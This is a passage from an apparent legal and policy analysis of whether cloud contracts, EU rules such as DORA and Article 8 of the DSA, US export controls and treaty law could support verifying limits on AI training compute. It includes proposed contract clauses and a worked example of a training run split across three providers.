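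### Europe's ban on general monitoring

European law restricts compulsory monitoring more directly. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation, prohibits any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Its introductory text lists cloud computing as an example of a covered service.

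A law that made providers scan every customer's memory for unlicensed training would almost certainly violate Article 8. In *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the ban to reject a comparable measure, a Belgian court's order that an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music.

A duty to report chip-hours is easier to defend, because a provider's own measurements aren't information that it stores for a customer. A provider could still object that the duty makes it look for signs of illegal activity. That objection would be strong if the law required providers to identify runs that were probably unlicensed. It would be weaker if they had to report every customer above a threshold, licensed or not, because they would only be reporting a number, and the authorities would decide whether anyone had broken the law.

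Article 8 doesn't prevent authorities from demanding information about a particular customer, and Article 7 lets providers voluntarily investigate illegal content without losing their liability protection for what customers store. Article 8 has no rule like the one in *Skinner*, so official encouragement alone wouldn't turn a voluntary check into a prohibited one. The provider would still have to comply with data-protection law and its own contracts.

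The EU could also change Article 8 by passing another regulation, or override it by concluding a treaty, but the treaty would still have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2017 the Court of Justice found that a planned agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data could not go ahead in its existing form because several provisions were incompatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. An AI treaty that required providers to report only companies' chip-hours would be much easier to defend, because those totals contain hardly any personal data.

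## Where does law already use cloud contracts to give outside bodies access?

European banks must write inspection rights for themselves and their supervisors into their most important cloud contracts, and the large providers have accepted this. American rules, by contrast, mostly require providers and chip suppliers to find out who uses the machines.

### Europe's access clause for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms working when their computer systems fail. A bank that runs its payments on AWS depends on Amazon's computers, so Article 30 regulates the bank's contract with the provider. The strictest requirements cover services that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances or interrupt its business.

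For those services, the contract must give the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations. Other contractual arrangements may not impede or limit these rights, so a bank and its provider can't bargain away the supervisor's access the way OpenAI could bargain away most of CoreWeave's power to look at its workloads.

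Someone who put a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, called the word "unrestricted" "very troublesome" and thought it contradicted the more detailed rules made under the Act. In practice the right has limits. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties may agree on "alternative assurance levels", such as an independent test report in place of a visit to a shared storage system. The Act's introductory text, as quoted in ISO Docs' *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, also makes the supervisor's right subject to the protection of confidential information.

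A provider with hundreds of financial customers would struggle to host a separate inspection for each, and few banks have staff who could carry one out. The detailed rules therefore allow pooled audits, in which several banks appoint one team and share the cost and the findings. A bank may also use certificates and the provider's own audit reports, but it may not rely on these alone indefinitely for critical functions. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, an association of European banks and insurers, has audited both AWS and Google Cloud. Such a team examines controls that all customers share, such as how the provider decides which employees may enter a data centre, so it doesn't need to see what any one customer is running.

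### How the providers wrote it into their terms

AWS, Microsoft and Google put these rights in separate documents for financial customers rather than in their ordinary published terms. AWS uses an addendum. Microsoft's Financial Services Amendment gives a customer's regulator a direct right to examine the service, including on Microsoft's premises, and to meet Microsoft's staff and outside auditors. Google's terms for financial customers grant audit, access and information rights to the customer, its supervisor and anyone either of them appoints. If an audit would put another Google customer at risk, the parties look for a different way to provide the same assurance.

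American law gives similar access without a contract clause. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets banking regulators examine companies that perform services for banks. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. An employee accompanied them, and they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away, a restriction that DORA's right to take copies addresses.

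### Supervisors who inspect the provider directly

Since November 2025, EU regulators have also been able to reach the largest providers without relying on any bank's contract. They designated 19 technology companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to the financial industry, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that, to choose these companies, the regulators first collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts.

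PwC Legal's list includes Equinix and InterXion, which lease data-centre space. Direct supervision can therefore reach landlords that no cloud contract covers.

Teams from several authorities examine each designated provider, which must name a legal entity as its point of contact and pay annual fees, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The supervisors may demand information and inspect premises. A provider that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The supervisors' recommendations on how a provider should run its systems are not binding, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks suspend their use of the provider. Outside the EU, the supervisors may inspect premises only if the provider consents and the host country's authorities don't object.

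These inspections all examine the provider, on behalf of customers and their supervisors. A limit on AI training would need the provider to help inspect the customer. A bank benefits when an auditor finds a weakness at AWS, but a developer that has exceeded a limit has no reason to want AWS to find out. DORA also gives a bank's supervisor no right to learn what OpenAI runs on the same provider's machines, and the protections for other clients would hinder any attempt to use it that way.

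DORA is still good evidence that legislators can put an access clause into the contracts of companies as large as AWS and Microsoft, including contracts with customers that negotiate their own terms. It is also good evidence that a provider can admit outside inspectors to shared buildings without exposing every customer's files.

### American rules on watching customers

The American measures differ a good deal in legal force:

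| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | Tells the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Apparently still in force, but with no final rule under it |
| Proposed KYC rule, January 2024 | Would require those checks, and reports on foreign customers' large training runs | Apparently never made final |
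| Export-control guidance, May 2025 | Warns that renting out chips for certain Chinese training runs may require a licence | Apparently still applies, alongside the newer rule |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let the Commerce Department license access to controlled chips through the cloud | Passed by the House only |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial capacity to Chinese and certain other companies | In force since 19 November |

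President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, to address hackers who could rent American servers under false names, launch attacks from them and abandon them before investigators arrived. President Biden's October 2023 AI order extended this effort to AI training runs, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering both.

The proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep the records for two years after the account closed. The records would have included names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. As under a flow-down clause, foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and providers would have had to stop dealing with any that didn't.

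The more ambitious part, on training, would have required a provider to report within 15 days if it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. Someone verifying a limit on training would want nearly the same information, though the provider would have had to ask the customer for some of it.

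Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. The instruction to check identities survived because it came from an earlier Trump order, so the lack of a final rule on identity checks is due more to the Commerce Department's choice than to a gap in its mandate.

### Shenzhen University and the intermediary

Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services. According to one document, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which American companies could not sell to China without a licence. It bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. The document didn't specify the project. AWS told Reuters that it complied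 with all applicable American laws, including trade laws.

AWS may well have been right. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Renting a user in Shenzhen remote access to an H100 therefore apparently required no licence, even though shipping the chip there did.

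The AWS customer agreement requires each party to obey the export-control laws that apply to it. That promise adds nothing where the law has a gap, so the university's use of the chips probably broke neither the law nor the contract. Even if the purchase had been illegal, the promise alone would have done little. If Yunda held the account, the warranty about sanctions lists covered Yunda and its owners but not its clients. AWS's billing records would have shown which chips the account used and for how long, but not that a university was using them. Reporters found out because Chinese public bodies publish their tenders, which private companies don't have to do.

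The purchase was also very small. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, which is well below what AWS charged for an H100 in 2024, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is at most

14,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

or one two-thousandth of a limit of 10²⁶. No rule about the size of training runs would have caught it. The case is evidence about identity checks, and for that purpose the amount hardly matters, since an intermediary could have hidden a much larger customer in the same way.

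### From guidance to a binding rule

BIS began to narrow the gap on 13 May 2025 by warning that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider may require a licence if the supplier knows that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, and the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask. But the guidance depended on the model's purpose, which is the fact about a customer that a provider is least able to check.

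In January 2026, BIS (2026) set conditions for exporters applying to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 in China, including that the buyer carry out customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The rule of November 2026 goes much further. BIS (2026) described its aim as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A licence is also required if an operator in, say, Japan starts renting chips it has already installed to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to National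 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 either way:

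990 × 16 ≈ 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The threshold therefore comes to about 760 such chips, close to the 750 that TechCrunch calculated, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Because the rule counts the capacity a customer can use and not the operations it performs, the provider doesn't need to know which number format the customer used or estimate utilisation, two problems that make training runs hard to count. But the threshold is very low. Running at their full peak, 760 of these chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

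Some parts of the rule still depend on what the customer does with the chips. An operator needs no licence if the computing serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and in particular must not generate new content. None of the classifiers described earlier was tested on that distinction, so an operator would probably have to rely on what the customer reports. The rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply a model for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

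### Checks passed down by contract

BIS has no direct relationship with most foreign data centres, so the rule works through the companies that sell them chips. A supplier must tell the recipient that a later change of use may need a licence. To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, the supplier is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. The law firms disagree slightly about what happens if the data centre won't answer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, while Jones Day describes the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve.

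Either way, a data centre that wants more American chips has to be able to answer, so its own contracts need clauses that let it do so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to look into their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the information they need. An operator bound by terms like CoreWeave's with OpenAI could be unable to answer its supplier's questions without breaching its customer's confidentiality clause.

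Other records about chips and data centres are also growing. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier gives BIS a monthly report listing the type and number of chips and the end users for each transaction. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

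The rule has gaps. It applies to chips that leave the United States, so it apparently doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The rule also adds up capacity across several data centres only if they share work as a single system, so a company could rent 500 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and stay under the threshold at every one. The company would have trouble training one large model on chips spread across them, but it could run many smaller jobs.

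### Does the Commerce Department have the power?

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate cloud access. It then issued the rule without one, so it may struggle to defend parts of the rule in court, and WilmerHale calls BIS's authority unclear. BIS also maintains that its rules have covered some of these rentals since October 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. WilmerHale says this older duty applies when, for example, a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

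The strongest argument for the rule is that it regulates what happens to a chip after export, which export law has long done. The argument against it is that renting out time on a chip doesn't transfer the chip to anybody, as BIS itself advised for more than a decade. The part of the rule that controls new shipments therefore looks legally safer than the part that treats a change of customer as a transfer.

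The Act would remove most of this doubt by adding "remote access" to the activities that BIS may license and punish. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate version, US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), went to the Banking Committee in December 2025 and had not become law by mid-November 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lawmakers were also trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One circulating draft would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips, Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December.

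### Are customer checks worth the trouble?

The first argument for checks is consistency. It makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip but let it rent the same chip by the hour, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to close the gap for this reason. FDD Action (2026) adds that BIS could not require a licence even when someone used controlled chips to train a model. Checks would also let a verifier add up one customer's chip-hours across several providers.

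The cost depends largely on whom the rule covers. The 2024 proposal applied to foreign customers of every size, and a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Someone renting a small server for a personal website would have had to prove who they were, and a small provider would have needed much the same procedures as AWS. Heim and colleagues' narrower version, which covers only direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing, would affect few customers, most of them companies that already sign contracts and pass credit checks. The wider rule would be much more expensive and provide very little extra information for finding large training runs.

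The privacy objection also weakens as the threshold rises. A register of everyone who rents a server could expose journalists or dissidents, and could leak. A list of companies that rent more than 1,000 AI chips would contain little personal information. The constitutional and statutory limits described earlier would still apply to how an American agency obtains the list.

A harder objection to answer is that identity checks are easy to satisfy on paper. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a major customer of Nvidia, yet it faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents spent months investigating it before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, and BIS put it on its list of restricted companies only on 23 November 2026. Knowing the company's name would have helped little, because the difficulty was establishing whom it served.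 This is a reason to ask about customers' customers, as the new rule does, and to expect little from identity documents.

Another risk is that customers will leave for foreign clouds. The Blaze's opinion article *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) accepts that the gap is real but objects that the House bill does more than close it. It argues that friendly countries will build alternatives if they think Washington can cut them off under broad, discretionary rules. The sponsors describe the bill more narrowly, as covering access by people and companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

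How many customers would leave depends on whether the duty applies to providers or to chips. The 2024 proposal applied it to American providers, so a customer could have avoided the checks by renting the same Nvidia chips from a foreign company. The November rule applies it to the chips, so a foreign operator with American chips gains no advantage over AWS's data centres abroad. To avoid the checks, a customer would have to find a cloud that runs on chips outside American control. In late 2026 that was still a considerable disadvantage for the largest training runs, but it shrinks as Chinese chips improve, and the rule gives Chinese developers another reason to buy them.

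## Could cloud contracts carry treaty verification down to customers?

The American chip rule of November 2026 requires each company in a chain to ask the next what it does with the chips. A treaty limiting AI training would need a longer chain, from governments down to the people who run the training code. Cloud contracts could form the lower part of that chain, but their present terms give providers little power to act on a treaty until it has force in national law.

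### What binds each link

| Link | What binds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty to state | International law | Other states can complain, but usually can't make a company act |
| State to provider | Statute, regulation or official order | The legislature may never pass one |
| Provider to customer | Published terms or a negotiated agreement | The necessary clauses are missing, and large customers can refuse them |
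| Customer to its own users | The customer's own terms, and its responsibility to the provider | The provider usually has no contract with these users |

Published terms already cover the relationship between customers and their End Users fairly well. AWS holds customers responsible for their End Users and requires them to immediately suspend any End User they find violating the terms. AWS counts companies as End Users, including those that get access through another user, while Google counts only individuals. If a developer trains a model under another company's Google account, the developer's engineers may be End Users but the developer itself is not, although the account holder must still make sure the engineers follow the terms.

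Both providers forbid customers to resell the service, but Google lets customers build its cloud services into an application with "material value independent of the Services". A start-up that sold a training platform running on Google's chips would probably meet that condition, and its clients could train large models without dealing with Google.

A flow-down clause could reach those clients, and Google already has a similar clause for a different purpose. It requires customers who mainly host other people's content to publish a policy on what they prohibit, give people a way to report violations, and deal with the reports promptly. A training platform could similarly be required to tell its clients about the limit, ask them about large runs, and record who carried them out.

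### When would a treaty count as law?

AWS may disclose customer content when necessary to comply with "the law", and Google may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that applicable law requires it. Whether a treaty counts as law depends on the country. In the United States, the leading case is the Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008).

José Ernesto Medellín was a Mexican national on death row in Texas. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the United States had failed to inform him and 50 other Mexicans of their rights under a treaty on consular relations, and that they were entitled to a review of their convictions. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the decision. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the decision nor the memorandum bound Texas. A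 treaty is binding domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself shows that it was meant to be "self-executing" and the United States ratified it on that basis. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the United States was still obliged under international law to review his conviction.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied heavily on the treaties' wording. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the justices read as a promise of future action by the government. The Charter's remedy for a breach is diplomatic, a referral to the Security Council, and the justices took this as evidence that the judgments weren't meant to be enforceable in domestic courts.

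An AI treaty might well have both features: each state would undertake to prevent unlicensed runs, and a council of member states would hear complaints. If so, American providers would have no new "law" to comply with until Congress acted. An informal understanding between presidents, such as the one Trump and Xi reached in November 2026, would be even less likely to count as "law".

Negotiators could instead write a treaty that binds companies directly, and the Senate could approve it on that understanding. Even then, American lawyers generally accept that a treaty can't create a crime without a statute.

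In *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, Sloss (2012) criticises courts for seeking a "fictitious intent" among the treaty makers. He argues that the question of self-execution conceals two separate ones, and that courts should decide how a treaty takes effect domestically by looking at the constitutional and statutory rules on who has the power to implement it. That approach is useful here because the president may already have some of the necessary power. *Medellin* leaves the president free to comply with a treaty by other constitutional means, and export-control law might support a licence condition requiring foreign data centres to report large runs, though it would be a much weaker basis for rules about an American developer using machines in Texas.

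The answer may be different for AWS's European customers, whose contracts fall under Luxembourg law. In Luxembourg, a treaty that parliament has approved becomes part of national law, although a court would still have to find its wording precise enough to bind a company. In the United Kingdom, a treaty becomes part of national law only if Parliament legislates. The same promise by AWS could therefore allow disclosure in one country and forbid it in another.

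### When the treaty's members change the limit

A limit measured in FLOP would need regular revision. Ansari criticises the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for staying fixed while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If the treaty's members voted to change their limit, the new limit might not become law in the United States, even if Congress had implemented the original treaty.

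The closest precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2006 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows exemptions for critical uses of the pesticide methyl bromide. The Council, an environmental group, argued that the American exemptions for 2005 violated decisions the treaty's members had made by consensus. The court held that these decisions weren't "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts couldn't enforce them.

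Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006) quotes the court as saying that treating an international body's decisions as law would have raised a constitutional problem. Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to that body or authorised changes to a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. A concurring judge called the holding "precise and limited", so a court might rule differently on a differently worded statute, but that statute would face the same constitutional objection.

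Congress could avoid the objection by telling an agency to adopt each new limit by regulation, but this can be slow. The Environmental Protection Agency formally began the process for the 2005 methyl bromide exemptions in May 2002, when it invited applications (D.C. Circuit, 2006).

A contract could follow a changing limit more easily, because companies are free to adopt a standard that someone else updates. AWS's agreement already does this. Customers in several countries accept the "then-applicable" rules of outside arbitration bodies, and every customer warrants that it isn't on any list of restricted parties, including those of the UN Security Council. The Council can change who meets that warranty by adding a name to its list, without AWS changing its terms. A new clause could similarly refer to the limit the treaty's members most recently published.

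### Is an international verifier a governmental body?

AWS can disclose content only when a "binding order of a governmental body" or another law requires it, but it can terminate a customer in response to "requests of governmental entities". It defines neither phrase, though a national ministry is clearly both a governmental body and a governmental entity.

The sanctions clause suggests that an international verifier might also count as a government authority. It lists the UN Security Council, the US government and the European Union, followed by any "other applicable government authority". The word "other" implies that AWS regards the Security Council as a government authority. AWS could therefore argue that it may terminate a customer's contract when an international verifier asks it to.

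Disclosing a customer's content is harder to justify, because international bodies normally cannot give companies binding orders. Until national law made the verifier's orders binding, AWS might be free to drop a customer at the verifier's request but not to show the verifier that customer's content.

Google's terms depend less on who is asking for the information. The "Legal Process" that can oblige Google to disclose information includes requests made under "other valid legal authority". A verifier could argue that a treaty qualifies, but the process must *require* disclosure, so Google too would probably have to wait for national law. One advantage for a verifier is that Google need not try to warn the customer if it determines that a warning could obstruct a governmental investigation.

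### The clauses a provider would have to add

A provider could write the new terms in fairly plain language:

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Ban | You may not carry out an undeclared training run above the current limit, on our machines alone or together with machines you own or rent elsewhere. |
| Declaration | Before a large run, you will tell us and the verifier its expected size and dates, the chips it will use, and every other provider involved. |
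| Disclosure | We may give the verifier your name, the type, number and location of your chips, your hours of use, and our estimates of how fast and how much you have computed. We may not give it your code, data or model weights under this clause. |
| Check | If the verifier questions your declaration, you will answer within ten working days and keep the records that support your answer. |
| Suspension | We will suspend a run if the national authority finds in writing that it is above the limit and undeclared. You may ask for an urgent review. |
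| Flow-down | If you let others train models on our machines, you will impose these terms on them and record who they are. |

The duty to declare would remove much of the measurement problem. In the earlier example, the provider couldn't tell from a bill for 72 million chip-hours whether the customer had crossed a limit of 10²⁶ operations. If the clause required a declaration from anyone using more than 28 million chip-hours, the minimum for such a run, this customer would have to declare its work whether or not it had crossed the limit. Failing to declare would be a breach, which the provider could detect from its own bill. The contract could also require the customer to show that a large undeclared job was not training.

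The provider would still have to define a training run. Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to get around a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more computation when the model answers questions. A clause could cover the first three by counting the computation already spent on any model that the new one starts from or learns from. Computation spent on answering questions would be much harder to cover because it isn't part of training.

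A customer on AWS's published terms might breach them by making a full declaration. Customers promise not to disclose nonpublic information about AWS's technology, and AWS's confidentiality clause has no express exception for legal demands. AWS could therefore object if a developer described an unusual AWS cluster to a verifier. The new terms would have to permit the declaration. They would also have to require the provider and the verifier to keep the developer's information confidential.

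Someone would also have to pay for the checks. AWS's customers already reimburse it for legal fees and staff time when it must answer a subpoena connected with certain claims about their conduct. A provider could extend that rule to verification, though it would be fairer for the treaty's members to pay for checks that find nothing wrong.

The suspension clause would replace the "may" in current terms with "will", making suspension mandatory. The national authority would make the finding, so the provider wouldn't have to decide whether a disputed estimate was accurate. The clause should also release the provider from liability for complying. AWS already excludes liability for failures that result from "acts or orders of government", but Google's equivalent doesn't expressly mention government action.

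None of this would let a verifier take a provider to court. AWS's agreement, like Google's terms, generally gives outsiders no rights, with an exception for its indemnities. To enforce the terms itself, a verifier would need a clause granting that right, which providers would have good reason to resist.

### Changing the published terms

For customers on published terms, AWS could put these clauses into force by posting them, and Google could usually do so after 30 days. To gain a clear right to review customer data, Google would have to put the ban in its AUP, and changes to the AUP must be "commercially reasonable". Google's main agreement doesn't impose that condition on other changes to the agreement. A customer could argue that making developers report to an outside body isn't commercially reasonable when no law requires it.

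A ban might also conflict with both companies' promise to give 12 months' notice before they discontinue material functionality. A developer that had planned a very large run could argue that the ban removes functionality, although the provider would reply that every machine still works as before. Both promises exempt changes required by law, so the argument would matter mainly if the provider imposed the ban voluntarily.

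American courts don't always enforce a company's power to rewrite its terms. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a customer wasn't bound by new terms that his telephone company had posted online without telling him. The court reasoned that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court refused to let a bank add an arbitration clause under its power to change terms, because the original contract hadn't dealt with how to resolve disputes.

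If AWS only posted broad treaty clauses on its site, customers could challenge them on both grounds. AWS's agreement makes customers responsible for checking the site, but *Douglas* casts doubt on how far that protects AWS. Reporting customers to an international verifier is also a new subject, much as arbitration was in *Badie*.

However, both cases concerned consumers, and a developer that rents thousands of chips can be expected to read its contracts. A court would probably enforce the new clauses against such a customer if the provider had emailed it about them, given it a month or more to object, and applied them only to later runs. The customer must also have a real chance to leave. Google lets customers end the agreement at any time, subject to any financial commitments they have made. A developer that had committed to spend $100 million could fairly say that it stayed because leaving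 was too expensive, not because it agreed.

The safest method is to ask for fresh consent when a customer requests more chips. The provider could show the clauses on a separate page and refuse the order unless the customer accepts them. This method would take longer to reach every customer, but developers that want to train larger models regularly need more capacity.

### Changing negotiated agreements

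A provider normally needs the customer's signature to add verification clauses to a negotiated agreement. It could ask for one at renewal, but that may be years away. The seven-year deal between AWS and OpenAI reported in November 2025 would run until late 2032. If the customer wanted more machines before renewal, the provider could make the clauses a condition of the new order. In CoreWeave's contracts with Meta and OpenAI, order forms override all other terms, so one signed order could be enough to add the clauses.

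Developers would find it harder to refuse if all the large providers asked for the same terms. But if competing providers agreed to turn away any customer that didn't accept, they could face an antitrust claim. A statute could require common terms and protect the providers that adopted them.

The American government could also buy cloud services only from companies that include the clauses in their contracts with other customers. The legal basis for this would be uncertain. Several federal courts blocked a 2021 rule requiring government contractors to have their staff vaccinated, partly because they doubted that the president's power over purchasing went that far. Such pressure could also make a provider's monitoring count as a government search, as discussed earlier.

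### One run split among three providers

Suppose the customer with 30,000 chips splits its run equally among three providers. It could rent 10,000 chips from each for 100 days, or 30,000 chips from each in turn for about 33 days. Either way, each provider bills 24 million chip-hours, and the most the customer could have computed on its machines is

24 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

All three providers can truthfully report that no run above 10²⁶ operations took place on their machines. But if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the customer performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations with each provider and 1.04 × 10²⁶ in total.

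Using all three clusters at once would be technically difficult and fairly conspicuous, because the clusters would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 800 gigabytes. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter traffic in and out of a cluster, which can help show whether outside machines took part in a run. In April 2026 Ansari reported that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but the model in this example is 40 times as large.

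Moving from one provider to the next is easier to hide. The customer would need to copy its saved training state only twice, and each copy would take about 75 minutes over the connection assumed earlier. The provider might mistake the transfer for a routine backup.

Heim and colleagues recommend estimating how fast a customer computes as well as how much, so that a provider can identify a customer on course to cross a limit even if that customer leaves early. At 40 per cent of peak, 30,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days, so a provider could flag the customer during its 33-day stay. But 10,000 chips would take about 289 days, so a rule that flags customers on course to reach the limit within 100 days would miss one using three clusters of that size at once.

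Combining the providers' records is more reliable. A verifier that received all three could add them up to 72 million chip-hours and see that the customer had passed the 28 million mark. This would work only if each provider reported customers whose use was well below that mark. Suppose the reporting threshold were 5 million chip-hours a year, an amount that would cost about $10 million at the price assumed earlier. A developer whose chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach the limit. To complete that run within a year and stay below the reporting threshold at every provider, it would have to use at least 14 of them.

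Adding up records also requires knowing that the three customers are one, since the developer might rent through subsidiaries with unrelated names. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks' extra checks on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning reports on who ultimately owns those customers. They also compare split runs to "structuring", in which people divide a payment into smaller ones to avoid a bank's reporting threshold. American law makes structuring an offence even if the money is legitimate. A cloud contract could likewise prohibit customers from splitting a run to avoid a declaration.

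The proposed ban covers machines that the customer rents elsewhere, so an undeclared split run would breach the customer's contracts with all three providers. Suspension would work only if the national authority sent its finding to all three, because the customer could continue with any provider that hadn't been told.

### Contracts with and without a statute

The strongest argument for using contracts is speed. The Commerce Department apparently hadn't finalized its identity checks for cloud customers almost three years after proposing them. A willing provider could publish new clauses within weeks, and it already has the billing records needed to apply them. Trying the clauses early would also show which definitions caused problems before a legislature wrote them into law.

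Contracts can also apply across borders more easily than statutes. AWS signs up customers around the world through 16 companies. Washington State law governs the customer agreements of its main American company and of its South Korean, Singaporean and Indonesian ones. If a developer in a country that had refused to join the treaty rented from AWS, the clauses could still bind it, although its own country's law might prevent AWS from enforcing some of them.

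But a contract on its own gives the provider little power to punish a breach. Damages compensate for loss, and AWS loses nothing when a customer trains a larger model than it declared. The 12-month liability cap described earlier also protects the customer against most claims. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment whose purpose is to punish. The customer would mainly risk losing access to the machines, which matters much less once the run is over.

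A statute would strengthen the contract even as it is now written. If the statute let the government sue AWS for hosting an unlicensed run, AWS might be able to recover its losses from the customer. Customers must indemnify AWS for losses from third-party claims about the customers' violations of the law, and the liability cap doesn't apply to that duty. A developer would then have a financial reason to comply after the run as well as during it.

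Voluntary clauses are also easy to withdraw. AWS could delete them by posting new terms, perhaps because customers had started moving to a competitor that didn't use them. It would have no obligation to a government to keep the clauses, even if that government relied on them to meet its treaty commitments.

The case is therefore stronger for contract terms required by statute, much as European law already requires access clauses in banks' cloud contracts. The statute would oblige every provider to include the terms, override conflicting negotiated agreements and authorise disclosure to named authorities. Google could make the changes immediately, neither provider would have to give 12 months' notice, and no provider would lose customers to a domestic competitor by acting first. The contracts would still be useful because they would pass the duties on to users unknown to the regulator. Without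 a statute, the clauses could support a trial among willing companies, but they would be weakest against a developer determined to exceed the limit.

### The provider's interest in not finding violations

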